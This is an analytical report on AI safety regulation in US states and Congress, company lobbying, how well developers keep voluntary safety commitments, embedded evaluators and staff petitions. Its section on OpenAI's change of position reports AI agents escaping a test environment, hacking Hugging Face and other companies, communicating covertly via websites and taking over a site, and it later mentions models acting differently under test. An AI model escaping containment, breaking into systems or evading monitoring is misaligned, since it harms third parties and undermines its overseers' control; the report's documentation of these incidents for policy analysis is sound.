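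Many of the people writing state laws would also prefer Congress to act. Daniel Didech, who sponsored SB 315 in the Illinois House, said that "the states shouldn't be doing this". Massachusetts Governor Maura Healey called for federal regulation in September 2026 (NewBostonPost, *Maura Healey Calls For Federal AI Guardrails ‘Before It’s Too Late’*, 2026). *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist* (Moberg, 2026) reported that Barry Finegold, the state senator who led work on the Massachusetts bill, thought AI should be a federal priority but that states should step in. He and OpenAI therefore disagree more about what states should do until Congress acts than about who should eventually regulate.

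### OpenAI's change of position

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings* describes the letters from legislators that followed. Also in July, Anthropic announced that its Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during security tests. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, it emerged over the summer that OpenAI's agents had used more than ten other websites for unsanctioned communication and had taken over a German site, and that company officials had known about the takeover for weeks without disclosing it.

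*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked California in late August to add rules to SB 53. Lehane later described a rule the company had advocated there, which would have applied to incidents much like OpenAI's own. It would require a developer to notify another organisation promptly in writing if a model breaks through that organisation's security during development or testing and gains access to its protected systems or data.

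On 9 September OpenAI urged Congress to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned in December. Lehane wrote that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". The company wanted common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and incident reports. It also wanted mandatory pre-deployment evaluations, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. The rules would cover only the handful of companies building the most capable systems and would not restrict open models as such.

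That day OpenAI also endorsed four California bills. Two were the auditing bills, and the others covered children's use of companion chatbots and the screening of synthetic DNA orders. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* calls this a reversal and reports that OpenAI had lobbied against some of the four. Lehane says only that the company "did not endorse" some of them before, which may mean only that it stayed silent. Because the accounts differ and neither names the bills, it is unclear how large the reversal was.

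The endorsements also came after the legislature had passed all four bills. Newsom signed the two auditing bills the day OpenAI endorsed them, so its support is very unlikely to have affected whether they became law.

The incidents can't fully explain the change, because OpenAI had endorsed the Illinois audits before it disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The endorsement pleasantly surprised Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* (2026). In mid-July, Lehane's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) described a strategy of "reverse federalism", in which states adopt similar laws that Congress can later turn into a national standard. OpenAI had earlier asked states to defer to other frameworks, but it was now trying to make their laws alike.

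Even after the incidents, OpenAI did not welcome every rule. In August it warned Massachusetts about confusion at about the same time as it asked California for a new reporting duty. In September Lehane said OpenAI supported independent audits in the Massachusetts legislation. His statement fits the yearly compliance review, but he did not mention the 120-day risk reviews.

OpenAI may have changed its mind. Its own agents had got past its controls, and Lehane wrote that the company had reconsidered after a jump in capabilities. It also had commercial reasons to call for rules. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may prefer predictable national rules to a series of state laws and scandals. A company that expects to be regulated anyway has more influence over the rules if it calls for them first. Lehane's post is consistent with either explanation,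 so how OpenAI responds to specific clauses will be better evidence of its motives.

### Lobbying and campaign money

New York's legislature almost unanimously passed a much smaller bill in 2026. It would have required generative AI platforms to warn users on screen that output "may be inaccurate". Trade groups representing OpenAI, Meta and other companies lobbied against it, arguing that it might be unconstitutional. WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026) found in state disclosure records that Netflix and the Motion Picture Association also lobbied the governor. Hochul vetoed the bill in November because it applied even to artistic work that nobody expects to be factual.

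ChatGPT already shows such a warning, so complying with the bill would have taken OpenAI almost no effort. The lobbying is still weak evidence of OpenAI's own position, since a trade group may act on the wishes of other members. Google's position on SB 315 is uncertain for the same reason. Google and Apple both belong to Chamber of Progress, which opposed the bill, but the group's view may not match either company's.

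Much larger sums have gone into elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that can raise unlimited donations, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The fund supports a single national framework for AI regulation and tried to defeat Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress. On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it would give $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

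Opponents of state regulation therefore began with about five times as much as Anthropic promised to the other side. These were early commitments, and the groups may have eventually spent different amounts. Brockman gave as an individual, so his donation is evidence of how one powerful executive wanted to influence the law. OpenAI officially supported RAISE, which suggests that his politics and the company's public position can differ.

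Opposition has also come from the White House. A Utah bill, HB 286, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. After a House committee passed it without dissent, the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable. The bill died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts. The number of failed bills is therefore a poor measure of company resistance.

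### Did importance, scope or accumulation matter?

Psychologists expect people to resist a rule more if it takes away a choice they value highly. Developers probably value the decision to release a model more than any other choice affected by SB 1047, SB 53 and RAISE. SB 1047 could have prevented a release, and OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. SB 53 and RAISE mostly require developers to publish and report information, and OpenAI now says it supported both. OpenAI also accepted auditors who apply a developer's own guidelines but objected to evaluators who would use their own judgment.

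New York's warning label doesn't fit this pattern, because it would have restricted almost nothing that OpenAI wanted to do. The federal proposals don't fit either, because OpenAI and Anthropic both offered the government some power over the release of their models. OpenAI asked Congress for evaluations before deployment, and Anthropic drafted a federal bill that would let the government block a model, though only on narrow grounds. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage.

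Scope, in the sense of how many companies a rule covers, doesn't explain the large developers' positions. It should matter little to them, because all of the frontier bills cover them. SB 1047 applied only to very expensive models but met the strongest opposition. Illinois and Massachusetts both targeted the leading developers, yet OpenAI welcomed one approach and criticised the other. The warning-label bill covered every generative AI platform, which probably explains why film companies joined the lobbying.

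Scope can also mean how much of a company's work a rule covers, and in that sense the Massachusetts reviews were broader than the Illinois audits. They were also more frequent and closer to the release decision, so it is unclear from OpenAI's response which difference bothered the company.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 when no state had a frontier safety law and supported SB 315 when two states did. This is some evidence that the growing number of laws is not the main cause of its opposition, although the later bills were also milder and the models more capable. OpenAI appears to care more about how much a new law differs from existing ones. It says it also supported New York's revised RAISE Act, which closely resembled California's law.

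Anthropic's response makes all three explanations look incomplete. The company faced the same growing number of state laws as OpenAI, and the Massachusetts evaluators would have examined its models just as often, but it called for more state regulation while there was no federal standard.

### Cost, liability and smaller rivals

Cost explains some positions that the psychological conditions don't. Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, said that the Illinois requirements mirrored tests that leading developers already ran voluntarily. For those companies, the new cost was mostly the audit. The Massachusetts reviews would have added much more work. OpenAI supported the Illinois rules and opposed the Massachusetts ones, as a company that considered only its expenses might well have done.

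But Anthropic would have paid for the reviews too. It may have expected to pass them more cheaply than its rivals, or it may think the danger is greater than they do. The race model by Han and colleagues implies that two companies with the same costs could keep disagreeing about the Massachusetts measure as long as they disagreed about the risk.

Fear of liability could explain companies' reaction to SB 1047. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, a first violation could have cost $10 million and a repeat $30 million, compared with at most $1 million per violation under SB 53. Meta also released models that anyone could modify, and it feared being held responsible for what others did with them. The Massachusetts reviews could have created liability too, because after an accident victims' lawyers could quote a public report in which an independent evaluator had warned of the danger.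 OpenAI did not give this as a reason, but its lawyers were very likely aware of the risk.

Critics close to the White House argue, according to NDTV, that large developers are lobbying for laws that would preserve their dominance and raise costs for smaller competitors. The article reposted by SoylentNews makes a similar point about Illinois, where the leading firms could easily meet requirements that might be harder for others. An audit, for example, would occupy a much larger share of a start-up's engineers than of a large company's.

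The thresholds weaken the simplest form of this explanation, because a start-up with $50 million in revenue avoids the main duties of SB 53 and RAISE. OpenAI wants federal rules to exempt small developers and researchers too. Established companies could still gain an advantage over newcomers close to the frontier, which would cross the threshold just as they were trying to catch up. Small suppliers might also have to accept safety requirements in contracts, even if the law exempted them. Baker Botts expects proposals like Anthropic's to shape the safety terms that customers and AI vendors agree on.

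### A federal law that overrides the states

Both companies want national rules but have set different conditions for overriding state law. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's Federal Affairs lead, said that since 2024 the company has wanted Congress to override state AI safety laws only if it passes a very strong federal standard. His statement appears with a critic's replies in thezvi, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

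Anthropic's draft federal bill would have overridden some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Outside evaluation was the central part of the Massachusetts proposal that Anthropic had praised. Cimino argued that one national policy could be stronger and broader than separate state provisions, and that some members of Congress won't vote for a federal law unless it overrides state laws. He added that Anthropic would revise the draft to leave states a role in setting standards for evaluators. Thezvi replied that the draft was not a very strong federal standard, and that by circulating it Anthropic seemed willing to accept a compromise that Thezvi considered unacceptable. Anthropic may therefore support strict state laws partly as a way to get a federal one.

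OpenAI also hopes Congress will codify what the states have agreed on, though Lehane says this shouldn't freeze the requirements. OpenAI's preference for a national standard explains why it supported laws that resembled each other and objected to one that didn't. It can't explain why the two companies disagreed about Massachusetts, since both want a national standard.

In Congress, a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act combined a three-year override of state laws on AI model development with audits twice a year and penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Those penalties are far heavier than California's or New York's. If a company accepted them in exchange for freedom from state rules, that would show it was more worried about differences between laws than about their strictness. In June, 203 state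 legislators signed a letter against the override, predicting that the technology industry would use it in court to get state laws struck down.

The FRONTIER Act, a later House bill from the same two sponsors, is a better test of companies' motives. As first written, it barred states from imposing their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, has since reworked it to override only state laws that are less strict, but her Republican co-sponsor had not agreed to the changes by 1 December (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Under her version, every developer would face a national minimum, and a state such as Massachusetts could still demand more. A company mainly concerned that rivals might skimp on safety could support that version, but one that mainly wants to stop states from adding requirements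 would have to oppose it, even if it had called for national rules.

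## How well AI companies keep voluntary commitments, with and without law behind them

When Anthropic backed Illinois's audit law, it said that leading developers already ran similar tests voluntarily. If companies reliably keep their voluntary commitments, a law may add little except paperwork. Several research teams have checked whether companies do, mostly by comparing what they promised with what they later published.

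### The 2023 White House commitments

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed them in 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour, reward outsiders who report flaws and protect their models' weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards.

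Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company limits which employees can access its model weights. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on each question. They agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team resolved the disagreements. A company earned a point only if it had published evidence itself by the end of 2024.

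The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83% and Apple worst with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure is possible, because the other five companies scored at most 66.7%, so the average can't exceed 20.8%.

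A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company with good security has reasons not to describe it. The low average for rewarding outsiders who find flaws (34%) is harder to excuse, because outsiders need to know about a reward to claim it.

Some high scores are also misleading. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated images and sound, but half of them got most of their points automatically because they made no models that produce either. The other eight averaged 84%.

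The study can't show that signing changed how companies behaved. Every company reported what its models can do, but this also helps to advertise them. The first seven companies to sign scored an average of 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were closer to the first group's existing practices. This pattern seems to differ from the chemical industry's, where heavier polluters were more likely to join the Responsible Care program. To measure the effect of the commitments, researchers would need scores from before July 2023, or from similar companies that never signed.

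### What companies promised in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in extreme cases, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. By late 2025, eight of the 20 had published no framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

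*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The score on each criterion could range from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. The median company scored 18%.

Eight companies appear in both studies:

| Company | Evidence of keeping the White House commitments | Strength of safety framework |
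|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

The first column shows how much evidence a company published that it had kept its promises, and the second shows how much it promised. OpenAI could fully carry out its framework and still score 33%. But the companies that published the most evidence of keeping their promises also tended to promise the most, which is mildly reassuring.

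Almost no company described how it would find dangers it wasn't already looking for. All 12 scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on internal audit. Many also used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about serious steps like pausing development, which makes those commitments hard to break.

Scores are low partly because the benchmark is demanding, since aviation has had decades to develop its methods. Even so, a company that copied the best existing commitment on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The ranking also depends on what researchers count. Meta scored slightly higher than Google here, but a rating that included other conduct, such as research, put Google far ahead.

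Stelling and colleagues scored only what companies wrote, so the scores may be too low for careful companies with brief frameworks and too high for companies that don't follow their frameworks. For example, xAI's framework promised to share test results, but the company released its Grok 4 model without a model card.

### Promises that companies rewrote

A company can also avoid breaking a commitment by changing it. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared 12 pairs of successive framework versions from seven developers, tracking each commitment from the older to the newer. When companies changed an existing commitment, they weakened it, dropped it or moved it to another document about 75% of the time. The table leaves out Naver, a South Korean company, and two small revisions by xAI.

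| Revision | Before or after SB 53 took effect | Weakened, dropped or moved | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.0 | Before | 47 | 10 | 22 |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Before | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Before | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| xAI, August 2025 | Before | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | After | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | After | 6 | 10 | 11 |
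| Meta, version 2 | After | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Microsoft, 2026 | After | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| xAI, June 2026 | After | 24 | 10 | 10 |

The 75% figure excludes new commitments. If those are also counted as changes, weakenings make up a little under half of the total. Neither figure is weighted by importance. A company that drops a promise to pause development and adds a promise to publish a report has made one change in each direction, but most people would not consider the two equal.

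Companies were also less open about weakening their commitments than about strengthening them. Zhu checked whether readers could learn from a company's own account of a revision what had changed and in which direction. They could not fully do so for 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. For example, Google DeepMind had defined one danger level partly as AI that doubles the pace of AI research. It later removed the number, but described the levels as "sharpened" in its announcement.

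Only versions of Anthropic's Claude checked Zhu's judgments, which could bias the check because Anthropic is one of the companies under study. The models mostly agreed with Zhu about the direction of changes but agreed less about whether a company had announced them. A second person should repeat the coding.

### What Anthropic dropped

In earlier versions of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped this pledge in version 3.0, from February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

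Anthropic's new policy no longer calls for a pause when a rival is close behind. The reason is the same as in Han and colleagues' race model, where the only careful developer usually loses. If Anthropic stopped and a less careful company took the lead, the public might be no safer. But developers are also most tempted to cut corners when a rival is close. The new condition is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, which made no exception for competition, though Anthropic could still keep that promise by setting its thresholds higher, because each company chooses its own.

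Anthropic disclosed the main change, a loosening of promises that bound it alone, and explained its reasons at length. But Zhu found that the explanation did not cover 27 of the revision's 86 changes, even in general terms. One of these removed a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic published marked-up copies for five of its seven revisions, but not for this one, which was the largest.

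The new policy also added 26 commitments. It relies on published Risk Reports, several of which the nonprofit evaluator METR has reviewed. Outsiders therefore get more information about Anthropic's risks but less assurance about what the company will do if those risks are high.

### The 2026 accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it creates no new legal requirements, although Trump called it "morally binding". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page on which the companies agreed to four layers of control:

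- monitoring models for dangerous abilities during training and use, and preventing them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems

The last three layers address gaps, since most companies in Stelling and colleagues' study had written almost nothing about internal audit. But the accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, and leaves the companies to agree on standards among themselves. A company could therefore keep its commitment either by letting a team of specialists examine its systems for a year or by hiring a consultant for a week.

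### Letting evaluators inside

Two signatories had already promised more. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same.

Evaluators had often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, and some dangers depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model. Apollo had an interest in the argument, because it hoped to become an embedded evaluator and later did, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

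Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting company, as an embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but its staff may still be reluctant to embarrass a business partner.

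On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. SecureBio was also working as an evaluator, and Anthropic was in early talks with Hugging Face.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners but argued that the terms fall short of employee-level access. OpenAI said the agreements fulfilled its duties under the accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. If Mowshowitz is right, OpenAI kept its commitment under the accord, which was vaguer, but has so far only partly kept Altman's more specific pledge.

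Comparable announcements from Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI are hard to find. Still, within about two months of the pledges, two competing companies had agreed to let outsiders look further into their work, though no law required it. This is some evidence that voluntary promises are not always empty.

One explanation is that the companies expected to be forced to act. The Hugging Face attack had embarrassed OpenAI, and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the industry. On 18 September, California's governor issued an executive order that included the possibility of placing state-approved verifiers inside frontier developers, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Similarly, industrial plants kept their clean-air promises more often when regulators watched them closely. If the same is true of AI companies,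 they may lose interest in evaluators once the authorities stop paying attention.

For their results to be useful, evaluators need specific claims to test as well as access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or disprove them in public reports. For example, an evaluator with proper access could test a company's claim that it would notice any model trying to disable its monitoring. A general claim that the company takes safety seriously would be harder to test.

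### Signing the EU code, or not

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and Meta refused. Before companies decided whether to sign, IAPP (2025), an association of privacy professionals, reported that technology companies were pushing hard for more favourable terms in the draft. An OpenAI lawyer told the association's conference that the company wanted to know how parts of the code would work in practice. Companies can therefore lobby over a voluntary code, at least when signing it is the easiest way to comply with a law.

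Signatories of the safety chapter must review their frameworks at least once a year and send each update to the AI Office within five business days, explaining how and why the framework changed. If signing made companies more careful, their frameworks should have weakened less than that of Meta, which did not sign.

On the limited evidence available, companies that signed the EU's code of practice did not maintain their voluntary commitments better than companies that refused. In its first revision after refusing the code, Meta added 57 commitments and strengthened slightly more than it weakened. xAI, which had signed the code's safety and security chapter, weakened, dropped or moved 24 commitments in June 2026 and strengthened ten. It published no account of the changes, though it may have sent one to the EU's AI Office privately.

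Two companies are too few to settle the question. Meta started with more to add to its framework than Anthropic did, and California law probably gave Meta a reason to write a fuller one anyway.

### California's self-written rules

SB 53 made the framework compulsory for large developers in January 2026. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the law as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into something others can evaluate and enforce. The law doesn't set safety standards, however. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, it only requires developers to disclose "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

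California can fine a company for violating its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. Suppose one developer writes that outside experts will test every new model for biological-weapons risks, and another writes that it will consider outside tests where appropriate. If neither arranges outside tests for its next model, only the first has clearly violated its framework. The law therefore gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer the second wording.

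In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to cover its legal duties separately from its older voluntary policy. Stelling and colleagues judged the framework less comprehensive than the voluntary policy and scored the policy instead. Anthropic later moved its commitments on security audits into the framework. It also withdrew the first three versions from its website, so readers can see a list of changes but can't compare it with the originals.

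Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all revised their frameworks in SB 53's first year, with very different results. The law requires a large developer that makes a material modification to publish a justification within 30 days. Zhu found no public account of xAI's June revision, which changed 44 commitments. Failing to publish a justification would break the law only if SB 53 covers xAI and the changes amount to a material modification, a term the law doesn't define.

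No fine or lawsuit under SB 53 appears to have become public by November 2026. In February, the law's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, said it was too early to judge it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), published on 10 November by a group led by Scott Singer, is the most detailed study of the law's implementation. It treats SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and the state checks what they claim.

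Almost a year after the law took effect, the Carnegie report still discusses which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework should be and how to sort incident reports. It also says California needs more people who can evaluate models and must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. For now, it is easier for the state to rely on companies' own accounts than to check them.

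*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public-records requests. The office will publish only an anonymised annual summary, so the public can't tell whether OpenAI and Anthropic reported the break-ins of summer 2026.

They may not have had to. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists the events that count, such as theft of a model's weights or a loss of control that causes death or injury. An agent that hacks another company without hurting anyone doesn't clearly qualify, unless it also deceived its own developer to get past safety controls. This helps explain why OpenAI asked California in August to add a rule about such break-ins.

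### Did the law change conduct or paperwork?

If a company promises to limit access to its weights, it still has to restrict access in practice, and the restrictions have to stop a determined thief. The studies of frameworks cover only the promises, while Wang and colleagues looked for published evidence that companies had acted. None of these studies measured whether the commitments made anyone safer.

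Even companies' documents show no clear improvement under SB 53. Zhu traced 12 revisions, six from before the law took effect and six from after. In the earlier revisions, 78% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, compared with 72% in the later ones. Among the revisions that companies published an account of, three before the law and five after, the share of changes that readers could not fully identify rose from 60% to 67%. These samples are too small for either difference to mean much. But companies do seem to have already been weakening their frameworks before any of them could be fined for breaking one.

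Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens a commitment. This would take little work, since the company already knows what it changed. The list would also make the documents easier to audit, but it wouldn't show whether the company follows them.

Outside reviewers could check whether a company keeps its voluntary commitments. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) suggests first turning vague promises into specific controls. For example, a company that promises to protect its model weights might keep a list of people with access and have a manager check it every month. A reviewer could then inspect the list and ask why someone who left in March was still on it in June. The review would be less useful if the company chose only controls that it already met.

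Researchers could test whether a legal duty changes conduct by looking at promises that require a company to give something up. They could count the releases a developer delayed because of its framework, and ask embedded evaluators whether the developer would have delayed them anyway. If such delays became more common at companies covered by SB 53 but not at similar companies outside it, the law probably partly caused the increase. Almost all frontier developers serve California, though, so few companies would be left for comparison.

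### Choosing the method and choosing the goal

Companies opposed SB 53 less than SB 1047, possibly because SB 53 let them write the details themselves, as the experiments on choice would predict. But SB 53 also demanded much less, and that alone may explain the difference.

A law can set a goal and let a company choose how to meet it. In the cancer-prevention experiment, both options, sunscreen and protective clothing, protect people from the sun. SB 53 lets a developer decide how to test a model and also how much danger is acceptable. Letting developers choose the tests could reduce resentment among the people who run them, who may know better methods than a legislator does. Letting developers choose the acceptable level of danger allows them to comply with the law while setting a low safety standard.

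Other governments may copy both freedoms. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, in bills from New York to Michigan. California, though, may be moving towards firmer goals. On 18 November it recommended legislation that would set safety and security standards and provide continuing oversight of developers, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026).

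Legislators could start with what companies already promise. If one developer has committed to an internal audit or a named risk officer, its rivals can't easily call it impossible. Requiring the best existing commitment in each area would move frameworks towards the 54% that Stelling and colleagues calculated, and each company could still choose its own tests.

Under this approach, a developer may decide not to make a voluntary promise if it expects that promise to become everyone's legal duty. Lawfare discusses a similar problem with another California law, which requires "reasonable measures" against a different kind of AI harm. If courts judge what is reasonable by what most companies do, a company has less incentive to do better than its rivals. Lawfare suggests the state agency in charge could counter this by publishing guidance on matters such as acceptable error rates, so that the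 standard would no longer depend on what companies volunteer.

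## How staff of AI companies have responded

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, the California safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, but some of their own employees publicly supported it. In 2026 more than a thousand people at the leading developers signed a statement about slowing AI down, and one researcher's resignation prompted senators to call for new laws. These employees wanted more outside control of their industry, but they may not be typical of their colleagues, and their public support for a law doesn't show how well they would follow it at work.

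### Letters for and against SB 1047

In September 2024, while Governor Newsom was deciding whether to sign California's AI safety bill, current and former employees of the leading AI companies published a statement supporting it. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* reported 113 signatories, and Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* reported about 120. The signatories called it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm and to adopt reasonable safeguards. Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah and xAI's head of legal both signed.

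According to a breakdown quoted by Tech.co, 37 of the 113 signatories worked at companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. Their signatures are the most informative because these employees were disagreeing with their employers, though some people signed anonymously. The other 76 risked less by signing because they had left these companies or worked elsewhere, for instance at Anthropic, which supported the amended bill.

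A rival open letter, *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*, lists 228 names, a few of them twice. Most belong to start-up founders, investors, academics and people at policy groups. Only five signatories gave Meta (three), OpenAI (one) or Google (one) as their employer. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, signed as a professor at New York University.

We can't conclude from these numbers that supporters at the three companies outnumbered opponents by 37 to five. The statement in favour was specifically for people who had worked at AI companies, whereas anybody could sign the veto letter. Employees who disliked the bill also had little reason to sign anything, because their companies were already lobbying against it.

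The veto letter's signatories mostly worried about start-ups and openly released models. Siddhartha Jain, a research scientist at the chip maker Nvidia, wrote that the bill would make it "far too risky" for large organisations to release models that others could build on. Legislators could have addressed that objection by changing who was liable for modified models. Other signatories wrote only that the bill would kill innovation, an objection that no amendment could have addressed.

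An anonymous researcher at a top AI company told The Nation (2024) that colleagues working on safety "seem broadly supportive" of SB 1047 and were annoyed by Anthropic's letter asking for changes to the bill. But this is one person's impression of colleagues who had chosen to work on safety.

### The same promises, with a penalty

Two former OpenAI employees, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, gave the most detailed argument from staff for SB 1047. They had resigned because they no longer trusted OpenAI to develop AI safely. In the *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), sent to Newsom and legislative leaders in August, they argued that AI developers had already "largely agreed" to the bill's requirements in voluntary commitments to the White House and at the Seoul summit. The main difference, they wrote, was that the bill would require companies to show that they were keeping these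 promises and would hold them accountable if they weren't.

If this is right, OpenAI opposed a bill that would have made mandatory much of what it had pledged to do voluntarily. The bill's large fines are a simpler explanation for this than an objection to mandatory rules in themselves. The bill also went further than the pledges in some respects, such as requiring a yearly audit.

OpenAI's opposition doesn't prove that it planned to break its promises either. The company later scored highest in the study of the White House commitments, though Saunders and Kokotajlo described problems that a study of published evidence could easily miss. They said, for instance, that OpenAI had violated its own safety procedures by releasing GPT-4 in India.

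Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, made a similar argument for SB 53. In a California Senate press release, he said that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments" and creates a level playing field.

Saunders and Kokotajlo also dismissed fears that developers would leave California. They pointed out that OpenAI had made the same threat over the EU's AI Act without carrying it out, and that SB 1047 would have covered anyone doing business in the state. But Jeffrey Quesnelle, a founder of the start-up Nous Research, wrote alongside the veto letter that his company had begun moving its offices out of California, a decision that a founder makes for the company's staff. Because Newsom vetoed the bill, nobody can know how many other companies would have followed.

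### Pacing the Frontier

*Pacing the Frontier*, the largest public statement by AI staff, came out on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. It warns that companies may soon automate AI research and that capabilities could then grow faster than people can understand or control. It asks the US government to back international work on the technical and governance tools the world would need to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

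*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the list from the first day, with 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. By early August the number had reached 1,324, according to the blogger Simon Willison. The table compares the first day's signatures with those for SB 1047.

| Company | Staff supporting SB 1047, September 2024 | *Pacing the Frontier*, 28 July 2026 | Share of the 2026 list |
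|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Not in Tech.co's breakdown | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 15 | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 19 (Google DeepMind) | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 3 | 62 | 5% |
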